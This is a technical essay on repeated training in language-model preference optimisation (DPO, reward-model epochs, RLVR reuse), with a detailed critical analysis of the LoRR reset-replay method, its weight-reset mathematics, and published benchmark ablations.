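Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so small shifts per token can produce a gap of 20. If both responses have 200 tokens, a shift of 0.05 in each direction is enough. With β at 0.1, a gap of 40 gives a margin of 4. This cuts the pair's weight to about a twenty-eighth of its starting value, so a well-learned pair almost drops out of training. With β at 0.01, as in Liu and colleagues' runs, the same gap leaves the weight at 0.40.

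Mislabelled pairs instead gain weight during training. Suppose a labeller misreads one shopping problem and marks the wrong answer as better. As the model learns from the correctly labelled pairs, it starts to rank this pair against its label, so the pair's margin becomes negative and its weight rises above one half. If 5% of pairs are mislabelled, they begin with 5% of the total weight. Once the model has a margin of 2 on every correct pair and −2 on every mislabelled one, the mislabelled pairs have 28% of the weight. At margins of 4 and −4, they have 74%, so the later passes train the model mostly on mistakes.

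Disputed labels are common. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that its labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), researchers and crowdworkers agreed on about 63% of comparisons. Many of these disagreements are differences of taste rather than errors, but DPO treats every label as certain.

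A model can fit a mislabelled pair by undoing what it has learned about arithmetic or by memorising some detail of that one prompt. The training loss falls in both cases, so it is a poor way to tell which has happened. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) describes the result as a known weakness of DPO, in which the loss keeps improving while the model's responses stop improving or become worse than those of the initial policy.

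### How the preferred response can become less likely

The margin can also grow while the preferred response loses probability. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A small DPO step moves the parameters along g_w − g_l, which changes the two log-probabilities in proportion to:

change in log π(y_w) ∝ |g_w|² − g_w · g_l

change in log π(y_l) ∝ g_w · g_l − |g_l|²

Training can make the preferred response less likely because two answers to the same prompt usually share much of their wording. If they had nothing in common, g_w · g_l would be zero and the preferred response would always become more likely. Suppose instead that g_w has length 1, g_l has length 3 and their dot product is 1.5. The log-probability of the preferred response then changes by −0.5 and that of the rejected one by −7.5. Both responses have become less likely, but the gap between their log-probabilities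 has widened by 7, so the loss has fallen.

Repeated training on the same pairs should make the preferred response's probability more likely to fall. At the output layer, an improbable token has a longer gradient than a probable one. As training makes the rejected response less probable, its gradient g_l tends to lengthen. The part that g_l shares with the preferred response's gradient then makes the preferred response less probable too.

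*Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) tests 16 combinations of β, learning rate and training length on a model that handles customer-service tasks with software tools. One run overfitted, and its score on banking tasks fell to 0.01. Another forgot how to do airline and retail tasks. Neither a large margin nor high accuracy in ranking the pairs ruled out such failures. A better guide to which checkpoint to keep was whether the trained model still gave the preferred responses a higher probability than the reference model did. The runs differed in several settings at once, so they do not isolate the effect of repetition, but this check takes very little compute and would apply equally well to a run with many epochs.

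### Two hundred updates on one batch

Liu and colleagues tested whether early pairs damage learning from later ones, which none of the evidence above shows, by adapting Nikishin and colleagues' priming experiment to language models. They trained one copy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with ordinary DPO on mathematical pairs, making one update per batch. They trained a second copy for 200 updates on a single small batch, then normally on the remaining data. They tested both on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects.

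The primed copy had still not recovered in mathematics after training on all the data. Both copies also changed somewhat in other subjects, such as health and psychology, and Liu and colleagues attribute these changes to forgetting. They conclude that primacy bias occurs in language models, and they expect it to compound when an overfitted model generates its own training data, because that data will be poorer. The experiment did not test this compounding effect, because both copies trained on the same remaining data.

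If the test used the same 8,000 pairs and batches of 128 as the main experiments, the primed copy of the language model made 200 updates on its first batch and only about 62 on everything else. That is about a third of an ordinary update for each priming update, compared with about ten for Nikishin and colleagues' primed agent. The language model's failure to recover is therefore a weaker result than the agent's, because the model may have needed more training.

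The learning rate is another possible explanation. Liu and colleagues' standard schedule warms up over the first tenth of training and then lowers the rate along a cosine curve. If a single schedule covered all 262 updates, the rate had fallen to about 16% of its peak by the time ordinary training began, and any model would have learned slowly from then on. Restarting the schedule after priming would rule out this explanation.

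Even with the schedule settled, several explanations could account for the MMLU-Pro score. The primed copy may have lost plasticity. It may have learned as much from the later pairs as the other copy did, but started lower because priming had damaged its mathematical ability. It may also have learned to favour an irrelevant feature shared by the preferred responses in its first batch, such as length or layout. The training loss on the later pairs would help distinguish these explanations, but Liu and colleagues report only the benchmark score.

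Their ordinary run partly makes up for another missing control. It started from the same initial policy as the primed copy and trained on the same later pairs, so its better score shows that those pairs contained something to learn. However, the experiment did not test a reset. Resetting the primed copy completely to the initial policy would reveal little, because training it again would nearly repeat the ordinary run. A partial reset, such as moving the weights halfway back, would be more informative. If it restored the copy's ability to learn while preserving some of what the copy had gained, that would support using resets during training.

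The experiment also tested only one model and one extreme number of updates, 200. Liu and colleagues recommend a replay number of 3, and a harmful effect at 200 does not imply one at 3. Priming copies of the model with 3, 10, 30 and 100 updates would show where the damage starts.

### Why developers train reward models for one epoch

The practice of training on preference data for only one epoch predates DPO and comes from reward models. Ouyang and colleagues trained the reward model for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences, for a single epoch. With more epochs, the reward model quickly overfitted and its validation loss clearly got worse. Changing the learning rate by up to half made little difference.

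"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" reports that a reward model could overfit within one epoch. Labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs, with each response in eight of them. Shuffling all the pairs together therefore allowed up to eight separate updates on the same response in one pass. Putting all the pairs from a prompt into the same batch solved the problem. The number of separate updates involving the same text seems to matter, so an epoch is an imprecise unit of reuse.

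Bai and colleagues also typically trained their preference models for one epoch. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, offer an explanation based on rare comparisons. Suppose response A has a true score of 1, and B and C both have 0. Labellers compare A with B a thousand times but A with C only once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, there is a 27% chance that the one labeller who compares A with C prefers C. If so, the reward model can always lower its loss by raising C's score further above A's, and with enough training it will rate C far better than A because of that one vote.

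A short training run avoids this problem. Zhu and colleagues show that one gradient step from equal scores moves each response's score in proportion to its wins minus its losses. A has about 731 wins, all against B, and 270 losses, for a balance of +461, while C has a balance of +1. A therefore stays well ahead, and the single vote has little effect. Most preference datasets compare any two responses only once, so nearly all their pairs resemble A and C in this respect. A neural network is less vulnerable to the problem than this example suggests, because it also learns about each response from similar ones.

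Their remedy is to soften the labels as training proceeds. After each epoch, they replace every label with a mixture of the old label and the model's prediction. In their language-model tests, the prediction made up 70% of the mixture, so if the label is 1 and the model gives the preferred response a 60% chance of winning, the label becomes 0.72. With many comparisons, the model learns the true probability before the labels change much, but with few, the label drifts towards one half and stops pushing the model to favour one response.

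Zhu and colleagues tested this on a set of dialogues, using a 6-billion-parameter reward model to supply the "true" scores. Ordinary reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters began to overfit after one or two epochs, while the loss of those trained with softened labels kept falling. Language models trained against the ordinary reward models soon began to lose true reward, while those trained against the softened-label models kept improving. Training with softened labels must still be stopped at a sensible point, because in the simplified case they analyse, it settles only when the two responses have equal scores and the label is one half. By then the model has unlearned which response was preferred. They also found it useful to return to the best checkpoint at the end of every epoch, which is a mild form of reset.

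Some evidence suggests that extra epochs do less harm than the common practice of training for only one epoch would suggest. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) usually stopped training its reward models after one or two epochs, but when it used five, accuracy on unseen pairs did not fall much. This is compatible with the other results because accuracy and loss measure different things. Suppose a reward model ranks 70% of unseen pairs correctly and separates the scores in every pair by 1 point. Its average loss is 0.61. If further training increases every separation to 4 points, the model still ranks 70% correctly, but its loss doubles to 1.22 because it now makes its mistakes with high confidence.

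The stretched scores would still cause problems in the next phase. Multiplying every score by 4 has the same effect on the language model as dividing the penalty for moving away from the reference by 4. The language model then moves further from the reference, even though the reward model is no more accurate than before.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) tolerates much more repetition, at least by some measures. Ouyang and colleagues trained their SFT models for 16 epochs. Validation loss began to rise after the first epoch, but human ratings kept improving. They used only 2 epochs of SFT for the models they then trained with reinforcement learning. They don't explain this choice in terms of plasticity, but it is consistent with Runze Liu and colleagues' later finding that a model with 2 epochs of SFT gained more from reinforcement learning than one with 32.

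### Several epochs of DPO

One of the first widely used DPO models was trained for more than one epoch without apparent harm, although DPO uses the same Bradley–Terry loss as a reward model and might be expected to have the same one-epoch limit. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) trained this 7-billion-parameter model for three epochs on about 64,000 pairs. The model overfitted its training pairs, but its scores on two chat benchmarks did not suffer, and the final version scored higher on both than the other open models of its size in the comparison.

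Those benchmarks could not have revealed every kind of damage. GPT-4 scored both the responses in the training data and the model's answers on both chat benchmarks, so if the model had learned to exploit a quirk in GPT-4's scoring, its benchmark scores would have risen. Tunstall and colleagues also didn't train the model on new preferences afterward, so their result doesn't show whether it lost plasticity.

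*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) suggests the opposite. It used DPO to train Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and kept the checkpoint from the epoch with the lowest validation loss, which was generally the first. In one setting, the 70-billion-parameter model collapsed into counting or endless repetition, and preventing this required raising β from 0.05 to 0.2.

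Three differences could explain why the two projects reached different answers. The first is the criterion, since validation loss rises when a model becomes overconfident, even if its responses remain good. The second is how often the data repeat a response. The Llama project paired each prompt's one preferred response with three rejected ones, so a single epoch used every preferred response three times. The third is the learning rate, which peaked at 0.00002 in the Llama project, 40 times Zephyr's 0.0000005, with the same batch size for the 8-billion-parameter model. One epoch at that rate may well change a model more than three epochs of Zephyr's training did.

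*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) continued DPO for much longer, training a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model for ten epochs and testing it on 22,267 questions. It also trained a model with BDM-DPO, a variant that stops the model from becoming ever more confident in the first token of its answer.

| Training | Confident wrong answers | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, 1 epoch | 1,641 | 47.1 |
| DPO, 10 epochs | 2,138 | 42.9 |
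| BDM-DPO, 1 epoch | 1,580 | 47.7 |
| BDM-DPO, 10 epochs | 1,481 | 47.6 |

Under ordinary DPO, confident errors peaked at 2,409 after eight epochs, and the large fall in accuracy came only at the end. In the same study, a Llama model's accuracy fell only slightly after a second epoch, from 54.2% to 53.8%, but its confident errors rose from 102 to 132.

The variant also went through the data ten times but lost almost no accuracy, which suggests that the harm comes from margins that grow without limit rather than from repetition itself. This fits the DPO loss, which keeps falling as the margin widens. But these models were never then trained on new preference data, so the fall to 42.9% is evidence of overfitting or overconfidence, not of lost plasticity.

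These results do not support a universal limit of one epoch. Two or three passes at a low learning rate seem to do little harm on the measures developers usually check, but ten passes clearly can do harm. The right number of passes also depends on β, the learning rate and how many pairs share a response.

### Reusing prompts with fresh responses

In RLVR, where an automatic check scores each answer, models tolerate far more reuse. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models on math problems with GRPO. They kept total training fixed and varied the number of different problems. For example, a model given 50,000 problem presentations could see 50,000 problems once each or 2,000 problems 25 times each. Every subset had the same mix of difficulty and ran from easy to hard.

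Repeating the same problems up to 25 times hardly changed the failure rate on unseen problems. At 100 repetitions, the models clearly overfitted. Tan and colleagues conclude that the total number of training steps matters more than the number of different problems. Yiping Wang and colleagues went even further with RLVR in a 2025 paper, cited by Liu and colleagues, on training a model to reason from a single example.

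This is strong evidence that language models can benefit from heavy reuse, but it does not carry over directly to preference pairs. Tan and colleagues repeated only the problems, and the model wrote new answers each time. They also cycled through each subset, which spreads the repetitions out, whereas a high replay number concentrates them on one batch before the next arrives. Finally, they measured performance on similar problems, not the ability to learn something different afterwards.

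Repeating a problem has a different effect when the model writes new answers each time. Suppose the pen problem comes back for the fifth time. A fixed pair gives the model the same two texts again, while GRPO has it write eight new answers. If all eight say £8, they receive the same reward, so the problem contributes no gradient. A problem therefore stops affecting training once the model has learned it, whereas the gradient from a fixed pair shrinks but doesn't reach zero.

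A wrong label also does less damage in GRPO than in DPO. If the answer key lists £24 but the model reliably answers £8, all eight answers receive a reward of zero and again there is no gradient. In DPO, a pair with that mistake would have one of the highest weights in the dataset. But if one of the eight answers happens to be £24, GRPO will reinforce it.

Fresh rollouts also add scores for responses that a fixed dataset lacks. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT this way at OpenAI in 2022, running 256,000 episodes of reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts. Each prompt came up about eight times with a new response, and the model trained on each batch of responses only once. Although they reused prompts, they trained the reward model for only one pass over the comparisons.

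Training several times on the same rollouts is riskier. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) compares algorithms on small transformers that learn to copy or reverse sequences of tokens. On a reversal task, one of the algorithms, DG, reached an error of 2.0% when it used each batch of rollouts once, but its error stayed at 48.3% when it made four passes over each batch. DG also did worse with four passes in seven of eight further settings; in the eighth, its error fell from 0.35% to 0.05%. PPO, GRPO and the paper's own method were much more stable with four passes because they limit how far the model can move on one batch.

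Old rollouts are not always a problem either. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, study a model that makes S updates before it replaces the policy that generates its rollouts. During those S updates it moves towards a fixed target:

target(a) = π_old(a) · μ(a) / Z

- π_old(a) is the probability of response a under the policy that wrote the rollouts.
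- μ(a) is the average reward for that response.
- Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a model gives three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0.2, 0.5 and 1. The target probabilities are 0.22, 0.33 and 0.44. Reaching the target raises the average reward from 0.45 to 0.66, but further updates on the same rollouts would not raise it any more. With new rollouts, the target moves to 0.07, 0.25 and 0.68, and the average reward can rise to 0.82. Wang and colleagues prove that for any fixed S, the model converges on the best response as long as it keeps refreshing its rollouts. If the best response starts out very unlikely, some delay between refreshes can speed up learning considerably.

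Their target is finite, unlike DPO's, which helps explain why stale rollouts can be harmless. But the proof covers choosing from a fixed list of responses with unlimited samples, so the model cannot overfit, and the proof includes no neural network that could lose plasticity. The algorithm also draws new samples for every update, so S measures how out of date the data are, not how often the model trains on the same response.

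Preference training with fresh rollouts falls between RLVR and training on fixed pairs. When a reward model scores five correct answers to the pen problem, it still ranks one first and one last, so the problem never stops contributing to training. Reusing prompts with fresh responses protects the model from memorising particular responses, but not from repeatedly following the same errors in the reward model.

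### Three tests that would separate the explanations

A developer who suspects that repeated training has harmed a model can run three comparisons. The table shows the result each would give if the model had only one problem. "Fresh copy" means a copy of the initial policy.

| Problem | Fresh copy, trained on the same later data | Fitting new pairs | Proxy and true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of plasticity | Improves more than the old model | The old model is slower, or generalises less well | Both improve too little |
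| Overfitting to early pairs | Ends ahead because it starts ahead | The two models learn equally well | Both are low on problems like the early ones |
| Over-optimisation | Also gets worse if the scores in the data are flawed | The two models learn equally well | The proxy rises while true reward falls |

For the fresh-copy test, the developer saves the later data exactly as the old model received them, including any rollouts, and trains the initial policy on them with the same schedule. This is like giving a failed agent's replay buffer to a new agent. Any rollouts put the fresh copy at a disadvantage, because it has to learn from responses that another model wrote. If the fresh copy still clearly outperforms the old model, that is good evidence that the problem is in the old model's weights. If it does poorly, there could be more than one cause.

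In the second test, the developer trains both models on pairs that neither has seen and records how quickly the loss falls on those pairs and on held-out pairs of the same kind. Each model should use a frozen copy of itself as the reference, so that both start with a margin of zero and a loss of 0.69 on every pair. If both used the initial policy as the reference, the old model would start with margins left over from its earlier training, and its updates would be weighted differently. The developer should also include pairs from a subject in which the old model has not become worse, because a model may be slow to learn about average speeds simply because it has forgotten how to divide.

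The third test needs a judge that was not used to train the language model. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a separate preference model on each half, then trained the language model against one and scored its responses with the other. If the score from the first preference model keeps rising after the score from the second has levelled off, the language model is exploiting errors specific to the first. Zhu and colleagues ran a similar test with their 6-billion-parameter model as the judge.

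Two halves of one dataset reflect the same labellers' preferences. If those labellers favoured long answers, both preference models will score long answers higher, and the test will not reveal the problem. New comparisons from other people avoid this and also allow a direct check on the size of the gap. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response that scores 2 points higher should win about 88% of comparisons. If the new labellers prefer it only 60% of the time, most of the apparent improvement is over-optimisation, and restoring the model's plasticity would not help.

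## Reset Replay: periodic resets during preference training

Liu and colleagues built LoRR (LLM optimization with Reset Replay) so that a language model could train on the same prompts several times without the damage they had seen in their priming experiment. LoRR makes three changes to DPO and similar methods. It mixes preference pairs from the original dataset with pairs made from fresh rollouts, adds an SFT loss on the preferred responses, and moves part of the model back towards the initial policy before each round of training. Liu and colleagues call all three changes resets, but only the last resembles the resets that helped agents. A better score could come from any of the three, so the most informative experiments are those that remove only the weight reset.

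### The algorithm step by step

LoRR needs an initial policy, a dataset with one preference pair per prompt, and a reward model. If the dataset contains only a good response, the initial policy writes the rejected one. By default, a run on the mathematical data uses seven batches of prompts, three replays of each batch and five responses per prompt:

1. Make two copies of the initial policy. One is the model to train and the other is the reference model.
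2. Draw a batch of prompts from the dataset.
3. Have the current model write five responses to each prompt, and score them with the reward model. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses form a new pair.
4. For each prompt, choose at random between this new pair and the original pair from the dataset.
5. Move the model's weights part of the way back to their values in the initial policy.
6. Train the model on the chosen pairs with a mixture of the DPO loss and the SFT loss.
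7. Replace the reference model with the newly trained model.
8. Repeat steps 3 to 7 until the batch has had three replays, then return to step 2.

Each replay uses new rollouts and a new reference model, so only the prompts and the original pairs repeat exactly. When the pen problem comes up a second time, the model may train on the same £8 and £24 answers, or on two answers it has just written.

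The chance of each depends on the replay. In replay ℓ of L, the probability ε of using the original pair and the weight λ of the SFT loss are:

ε = 1 − ℓ/(2L)

λ = ℓ/(2L)

| Replay | Original pairs (ε) | Pairs from fresh rollouts | Weight of the SFT loss (λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The model trains on each original pair twice on average (the sum of the second column). It trains on about 28% of the pairs in all three replays and never trains on about 3%. This repetition is mild compared with Zephyr's, which made three full passes over its pairs at the same learning rate without hurting its scores on chat benchmarks. With the default settings, a reset may therefore have little overfitting to repair.

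Liu and colleagues describe the schedule as a soft curriculum, in which known good responses prevent early collapse and the model then learns increasingly from its own best answers. They also write that the first round uses only the preference loss, which would require λ to be 0. But their algorithm numbers the replays from 1, so the SFT loss already has a weight of 17% in the first round.

The SFT loss may dominate training even at that weight. When a pair's margin is zero, the DPO loss multiplies the gradient of the preferred response's log-probability by β/2, which is 0.005 at their β of 0.01, while the SFT loss multiplies it by 1. After weighting by 5/6 and 1/6, the multipliers are about 0.004 and 0.167, so the SFT loss pushes up the preferred response's log-probability 40 times as strongly as the DPO loss does. By the third replay, the ratio is 200. These ratios assume that the SFT loss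 sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens, as Liu and colleagues write it. Many training programs average the SFT loss over tokens instead, which would make the two effects equal in the third replay for a response of 200 tokens. LoRR is therefore either a modified form of DPO or mostly supervised fine-tuning on preferred responses, depending on whether the SFT loss is averaged or summed.

As written, the algorithm also wastes rollouts. In every replay, the model writes five responses to each prompt, but the algorithm discards them if it picks the original pair. Over three replays, the model writes 15 responses per prompt and trains on only one new pair, on average. Choosing between the original and new pair first, and generating responses only when needed, would avoid two-thirds of this work without changing the training data. *Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay* instead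 stores rollouts and trains on them several times. It finds that training only on fresh rollouts is a poor use of compute when generating them takes a lot of it.

### What the reset does to the weights

The reset in step 5 replaces each weight with a mixture of its current value and its value in the initial policy:

θ ← αθ + (1 − α)θ_init

With α at its default of 0.5, the reset moves each weight halfway back to its value before preference training. If training has raised a weight from 0.2000 to 0.2004, the reset lowers it to 0.2002. Rejuvenation uses the same formula in its fusion step, but only once, before reinforcement learning begins.

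Liu and colleagues call this shrink and perturb, but unlike the original method, it adds no noise and shrinks a weight only if the weight has grown since preference training began. Maheshwari and colleagues describe shrink and perturb as drawing weights towards an initialisation with high plasticity, whereas LoRR draws them towards a network that has already been through pretraining and SFT. At best, LoRR can restore the plasticity the model had when preference training began. It could reactivate a unit that preference training had made inactive, but not one that was already inactive in the initial policy.

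The reset also limits how far the weights can drift. Let Δ_i be the change that training makes to the weights in replay i. Each later reset multiplies that change by α, so after k replays the total distance from the initial policy is the length of:

θ_k − θ_init = Δ_k + αΔ_(k−1) + α²Δ_(k−2) + … + α^(k−1)Δ_1

If no replay moves the weights by more than u, the distance can be at most:

u(1 + α + α² + … + α^(k−1)) = u(1 − α^k)/(1 − α) < u/(1 − α)

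At α = 0.5, the weights stay within 2u of the initial policy. Without resets, the 21 replays of a default run could move them up to 21u away. A weaker reset, with α = 0.8, would allow a distance of up to 5u.

By default, LoRR resets only the output projections, the matrices that pass a transformer block's result on to the rest of the network, so the bound applies only to those matrices and all the other weights can keep drifting. The bound also depends on returning to the same point every time. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) uses a similar formula but resets towards the previous round's starting point, not the original one. Each round can then start further away than the last, and the total drift has no such limit. The paper warns against simply continuing from the latest policy, because the model's answers may become too uniform for later rounds to improve, or the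 model may pick up behaviour that it cannot unlearn.

By the same sum, LoRR quickly erases its early training from the output projections. At α = 0.5, the first replay's contribution falls to an eighth after three more replays and to about a millionth by the end of the run. An early mistake can survive only through its effect on the other weights, on later updates and on later rollouts. This decay directly counteracts primacy bias, but it erases useful early learning just as fast. If the model learned from the first batch how to split twelve pens into groups of three, the output projections retain that learning only if later batches reinforce it.

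The reset also leaves the model slightly behind its reference model, because Step 7 copies the trained model into the reference and the next replay resets only the trained model. Suppose training has widened the gap between the log-probabilities of the £8 and £24 answers by 4, and the reset removes half of that. With β at 0.01, the pair starts the next replay with a margin of −0.02 and a weight of 0.505 instead of 0.5. DPO therefore pushes the model back towards its state before the reset, but only slightly harder than it would without the reset.

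### Scores with and without LoRR

Liu and colleagues trained three small instruction-tuned models on about 8,000 mathematical pairs and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks. They compared one ordinary round of preference training, three rounds with fresh rollouts but no resets, and LoRR with three replays. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved, using DPO and SimPO:

| Model and method | Before training | One round | Three rounds | LoRR |
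|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B, DPO | 25.6 | 26.1 | 27.2 | 28.4 |
| Llama3.2-3B, SimPO | 25.6 | 25.6 | 26.8 | 29.9 |
| Phi3-mini, DPO | 23.4 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 23.7 |
| Phi3-mini, SimPO | 23.4 | 22.6 | 21.1 | 24.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, DPO | 37.1 | 37.1 | 36.9 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SimPO | 37.1 | 37.3 | 36.9 | 39.8 |

The three-round runs are the fairer comparison, because a single round gives the model less training. With DPO, LoRR beats them by 1.1 to 1.5 points. Liu and colleagues also tried three other preference losses, KTO, IPO and rDPO. LoRR had the highest average in all 15 combinations of model and loss, beating three ordinary rounds by 0.2 to 3.8 points.

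That consistency is the best evidence for LoRR, since Liu and colleagues report no error bars or repeated runs with different random seeds. The evidence is weaker than 15 independent successes would be, because all the runs share the same pairs, reward model and three starting points. The paper is a preprint in its third version, and no independent replication seems to have appeared.

Two of the six benchmarks are also very small. AMC23 has 40 competition problems and AIME24 has 30, so one more correct answer on AIME24 raises the six-benchmark average by more than half a point. On Llama with DPO, leaving out both reduces LoRR's lead over three rounds from 1.2 points to about 1, so that result does not depend on them.

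For all three models, LoRR outperforms three ordinary rounds by a much larger margin with SimPO than with DPO. SimPO has no reference model, so its loss doesn't tie the model to an earlier version of itself. The reset may supply that restraint, which would explain the larger gain even if the models had lost no plasticity.

A second experiment ran LoRR with DPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a larger model specialised in mathematics. Its average over five benchmarks rose from 34.4 to 42.1, 46.2 and 47.8 over three iterations. Liu and colleagues take the steady rise as a sign that resets and replays work, but they show no matching run without resets. The closest comparison is DPO-VP, another project that ran iterative DPO on the same base model, also with 8,000 training examples, and reached 46.9. LoRR scored higher on only two of the five benchmarks, Minerva and AIME24, and led by just one problem on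 AIME24. LoRR needed three epochs over two days on one graphics processor, while DPO-VP needed six epochs over three days. The two projects used different sources of reward, so this saving may not come from LoRR.

Most of the rise from 34.4 also needs an explanation other than plasticity, because the model had not had any preference training at that point. Its Minerva score alone rose from 10.7 to 36.0, close to the 37.1 of Qwen's instruction-tuned version. Liu and colleagues cite earlier criticism that gains from reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5 models may reflect peculiarities of those models.

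### More replays help up to a point

Liu and colleagues found that two, three or five replays worked better than one, but that ten made performance worse. Five replays scored slightly higher than three but took 66% longer, so they chose three. They expect the best number to be lower for tasks where preferences are more ambiguous, because repeated training would make the model fit errors in the reward, but they have not tested this.

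The replay number changes more than the amount of training. Adding up ε over L replays gives the average number of times the model trains on each original pair:

(3L − 1)/4

This is 0.5 for one replay, 2 for three, 3.5 for five and 7.25 for ten. So a LoRR run with one replay uses only half of the original pairs, while a run with ten replays repeats them many times.

Liu and colleagues attribute the decline at ten replays to overfitting on the current batch, which makes the model's next rollouts worse. If so, the reset does not fully protect the model from heavy reuse. But the resets might also contribute to the decline, because each extra replay brings another reset, which halves what the output projections retain from earlier batches. If every replay changes those weights by the same amount in the same direction, the last batch accounts for 87.5% of their total change with three replays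 and 99.9% with ten. The model may score badly after ten replays because it has forgotten the other six batches. Running ten replays with only one reset per batch would help separate the two explanations.

### Switching off the reset

Setting α to 1 leaves the weights where they are, so the reset does nothing while the rest of LoRR stays the same. Liu and colleagues tried this on Llama3.2-3B, and they also tried resetting every layer instead of only the output projections:

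| Training | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7 | 35.1 |
| DPO, one round | 40.6 | 36.7 |
| DPO, three rounds | 41.9 | 36.1 |
| LoRR without the reset (α = 1) | 41.7 | 36.1 |
| LoRR (α = 0.5) | 43.0 | 37.9 |
| LoRR with all layers reset | 37.8 | 36.5 |

The reset adds 1.3 points on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 1.8 on MATH, which contains harder competition problems. Without it, LoRR still has the mixed data and the SFT loss but does no better than three rounds of ordinary DPO, so its whole advantage on these two benchmarks depends on the reset. This is the paper's most direct evidence for the reset.

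The differences are small, however. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so 1.3 points is about 17 problems. The standard error of a single score near 42% on a test of that size is about 1.4 points, without counting variation between training runs. The MATH result is more reliable because the full test set has 5,000 problems, but it still comes from a single run of each version.

Another of their ablations suggests a larger role for the mixed data and the SFT loss. Liu and colleagues tested each separately on three models and report that both improved on plain DPO and that full LoRR did best. Plain DPO makes only one pass, so part of that improvement could come from extra training and fresh rollouts. They also trained Llama on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, with several fixed proportions of SFT loss, and tested it on MMLU-Pro. These runs improved little and began to overfit after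 about 400 updates, while LoRR improved much more. A fixed proportion of SFT loss therefore does not explain LoRR's gains there, although LoRR differed from those runs in its data as well as its resets.

Resetting all the layers returned the GSM8K score almost exactly to its starting value, eliminating the gain seen with ordinary DPO. This is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which resets help by restoring plasticity. If rigid weights had been the main obstacle, resetting more of them should have helped, or at least done little harm. The better result with a partial reset suggests that the model needs some weights that are not reset, where it can accumulate what it learns. By default, LoRR resets only part of the network and leaves the rest free for this.

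*FIRE* (2026) found a similar drawback in continual pretraining, where a language model keeps training on new text. A full reset restored plasticity but did worse overall than continuing from the existing model, which had lost some plasticity. LoRR's reset of all layers is much milder because it keeps part of each trained weight, but the model has far fewer updates in which to recover.

### Resets compared with a stronger KL penalty

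If a reset helps mainly by keeping the model near its starting point, a developer could get the same benefit by raising β, which strengthens the usual penalty on KL divergence from the reference model. That penalty depends on the models' outputs and applies at every update, while LoRR's reset changes the weights directly and only between rounds.

Liu and colleagues argue that a strong penalty restricts learning too much, while a reset lets the model continue to learn and revives dead neurons. To test this, they ran ordinary DPO with β between 0.01 and 1 and compared it with LoRR. The table adds a second average for each model that leaves out the two small competitions:

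| Training | Llama, all six | Llama, four larger | Qwen, all six | Qwen, four larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.01 | 26.1 | 34.5 | 37.1 | 49.5 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 27.2 | 34.1 | 39.4 | 49.3 |
| DPO, β = 0.5 | 27.5 | 33.9 | 38.1 | 49.4 |
| DPO, β = 1 | 27.4 | 34.2 | 39.6 | 50.3 |
| LoRR | 28.4 | 36.3 | 39.9 | 50.1 |

On Qwen2.5-3B, raising β to 1 brings ordinary DPO to 39.6, 0.3 points behind LoRR, and puts it slightly ahead on the four larger benchmarks. A developer could therefore get nearly all of LoRR's benefit on this model by changing β, without generating any rollouts. LoRR does better on Llama, where it raises the average on the larger benchmarks by 1.8 points. A stronger penalty slightly lowers that average, and it improves the overall average only through a few competition problems.

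Even the small lead on Qwen is doubtful, because two of the paper's tables disagree. Qwen trained with DPO and LoRR averages 37.95 in the main comparison (38.0 in the earlier table here) but 39.9 in the comparison with KL penalties. Nearly all the scores match. The gap comes from AMC23 (32.5 in one table, 27.5 in the other) and AIME24 (6.7 in one, 0 in the other), a difference of two problems on each competition. With the lower average, LoRR would fall behind DPO at all three of the stronger settings. If the tables come from separate runs, a difference of four problems is enough to reverse the ranking, and if they come from the same run, one of them contains an error.

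The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the reset, because LoRR differs from these DPO runs in its replays, rollouts and SFT loss. Running LoRR with α = 1 and a range of β values would show whether a penalty can replace the reset when the preference data is reused heavily.

Two other studies compared moving weights back towards earlier values with using a KL penalty, and in both, moving the weights worked better. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) averaged a trained model's weights with those of the initial model and compared the result with KL penalties of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. A larger penalty reduced forgetting somewhat, but averaging gave a much better balance between learning the preferences and keeping old abilities. The study measured forgetting, not plasticity, so LoRR's scores might also rise because moving the weights halfway back recovers mathematical skills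 that preference training had weakened.

*Slow-Fast Policy Optimization* (2025) is closer to LoRR because it makes several updates in a row and then pulls the weights back by interpolation. It trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning. With three updates between interpolations, the model scored 45.4 after 200 steps, compared with 40.6 when a KL penalty was used instead of interpolation. With seven updates, it scored 46.1, while the version with the penalty became unstable after step 80 and its score fell to zero. This supports the idea that moving the weights back makes repeated updates safer. But the size of the advantage depends on how well the penalty was tuned, and a sudden collapse points to unstable training more than to a gradual loss of the ability to learn.

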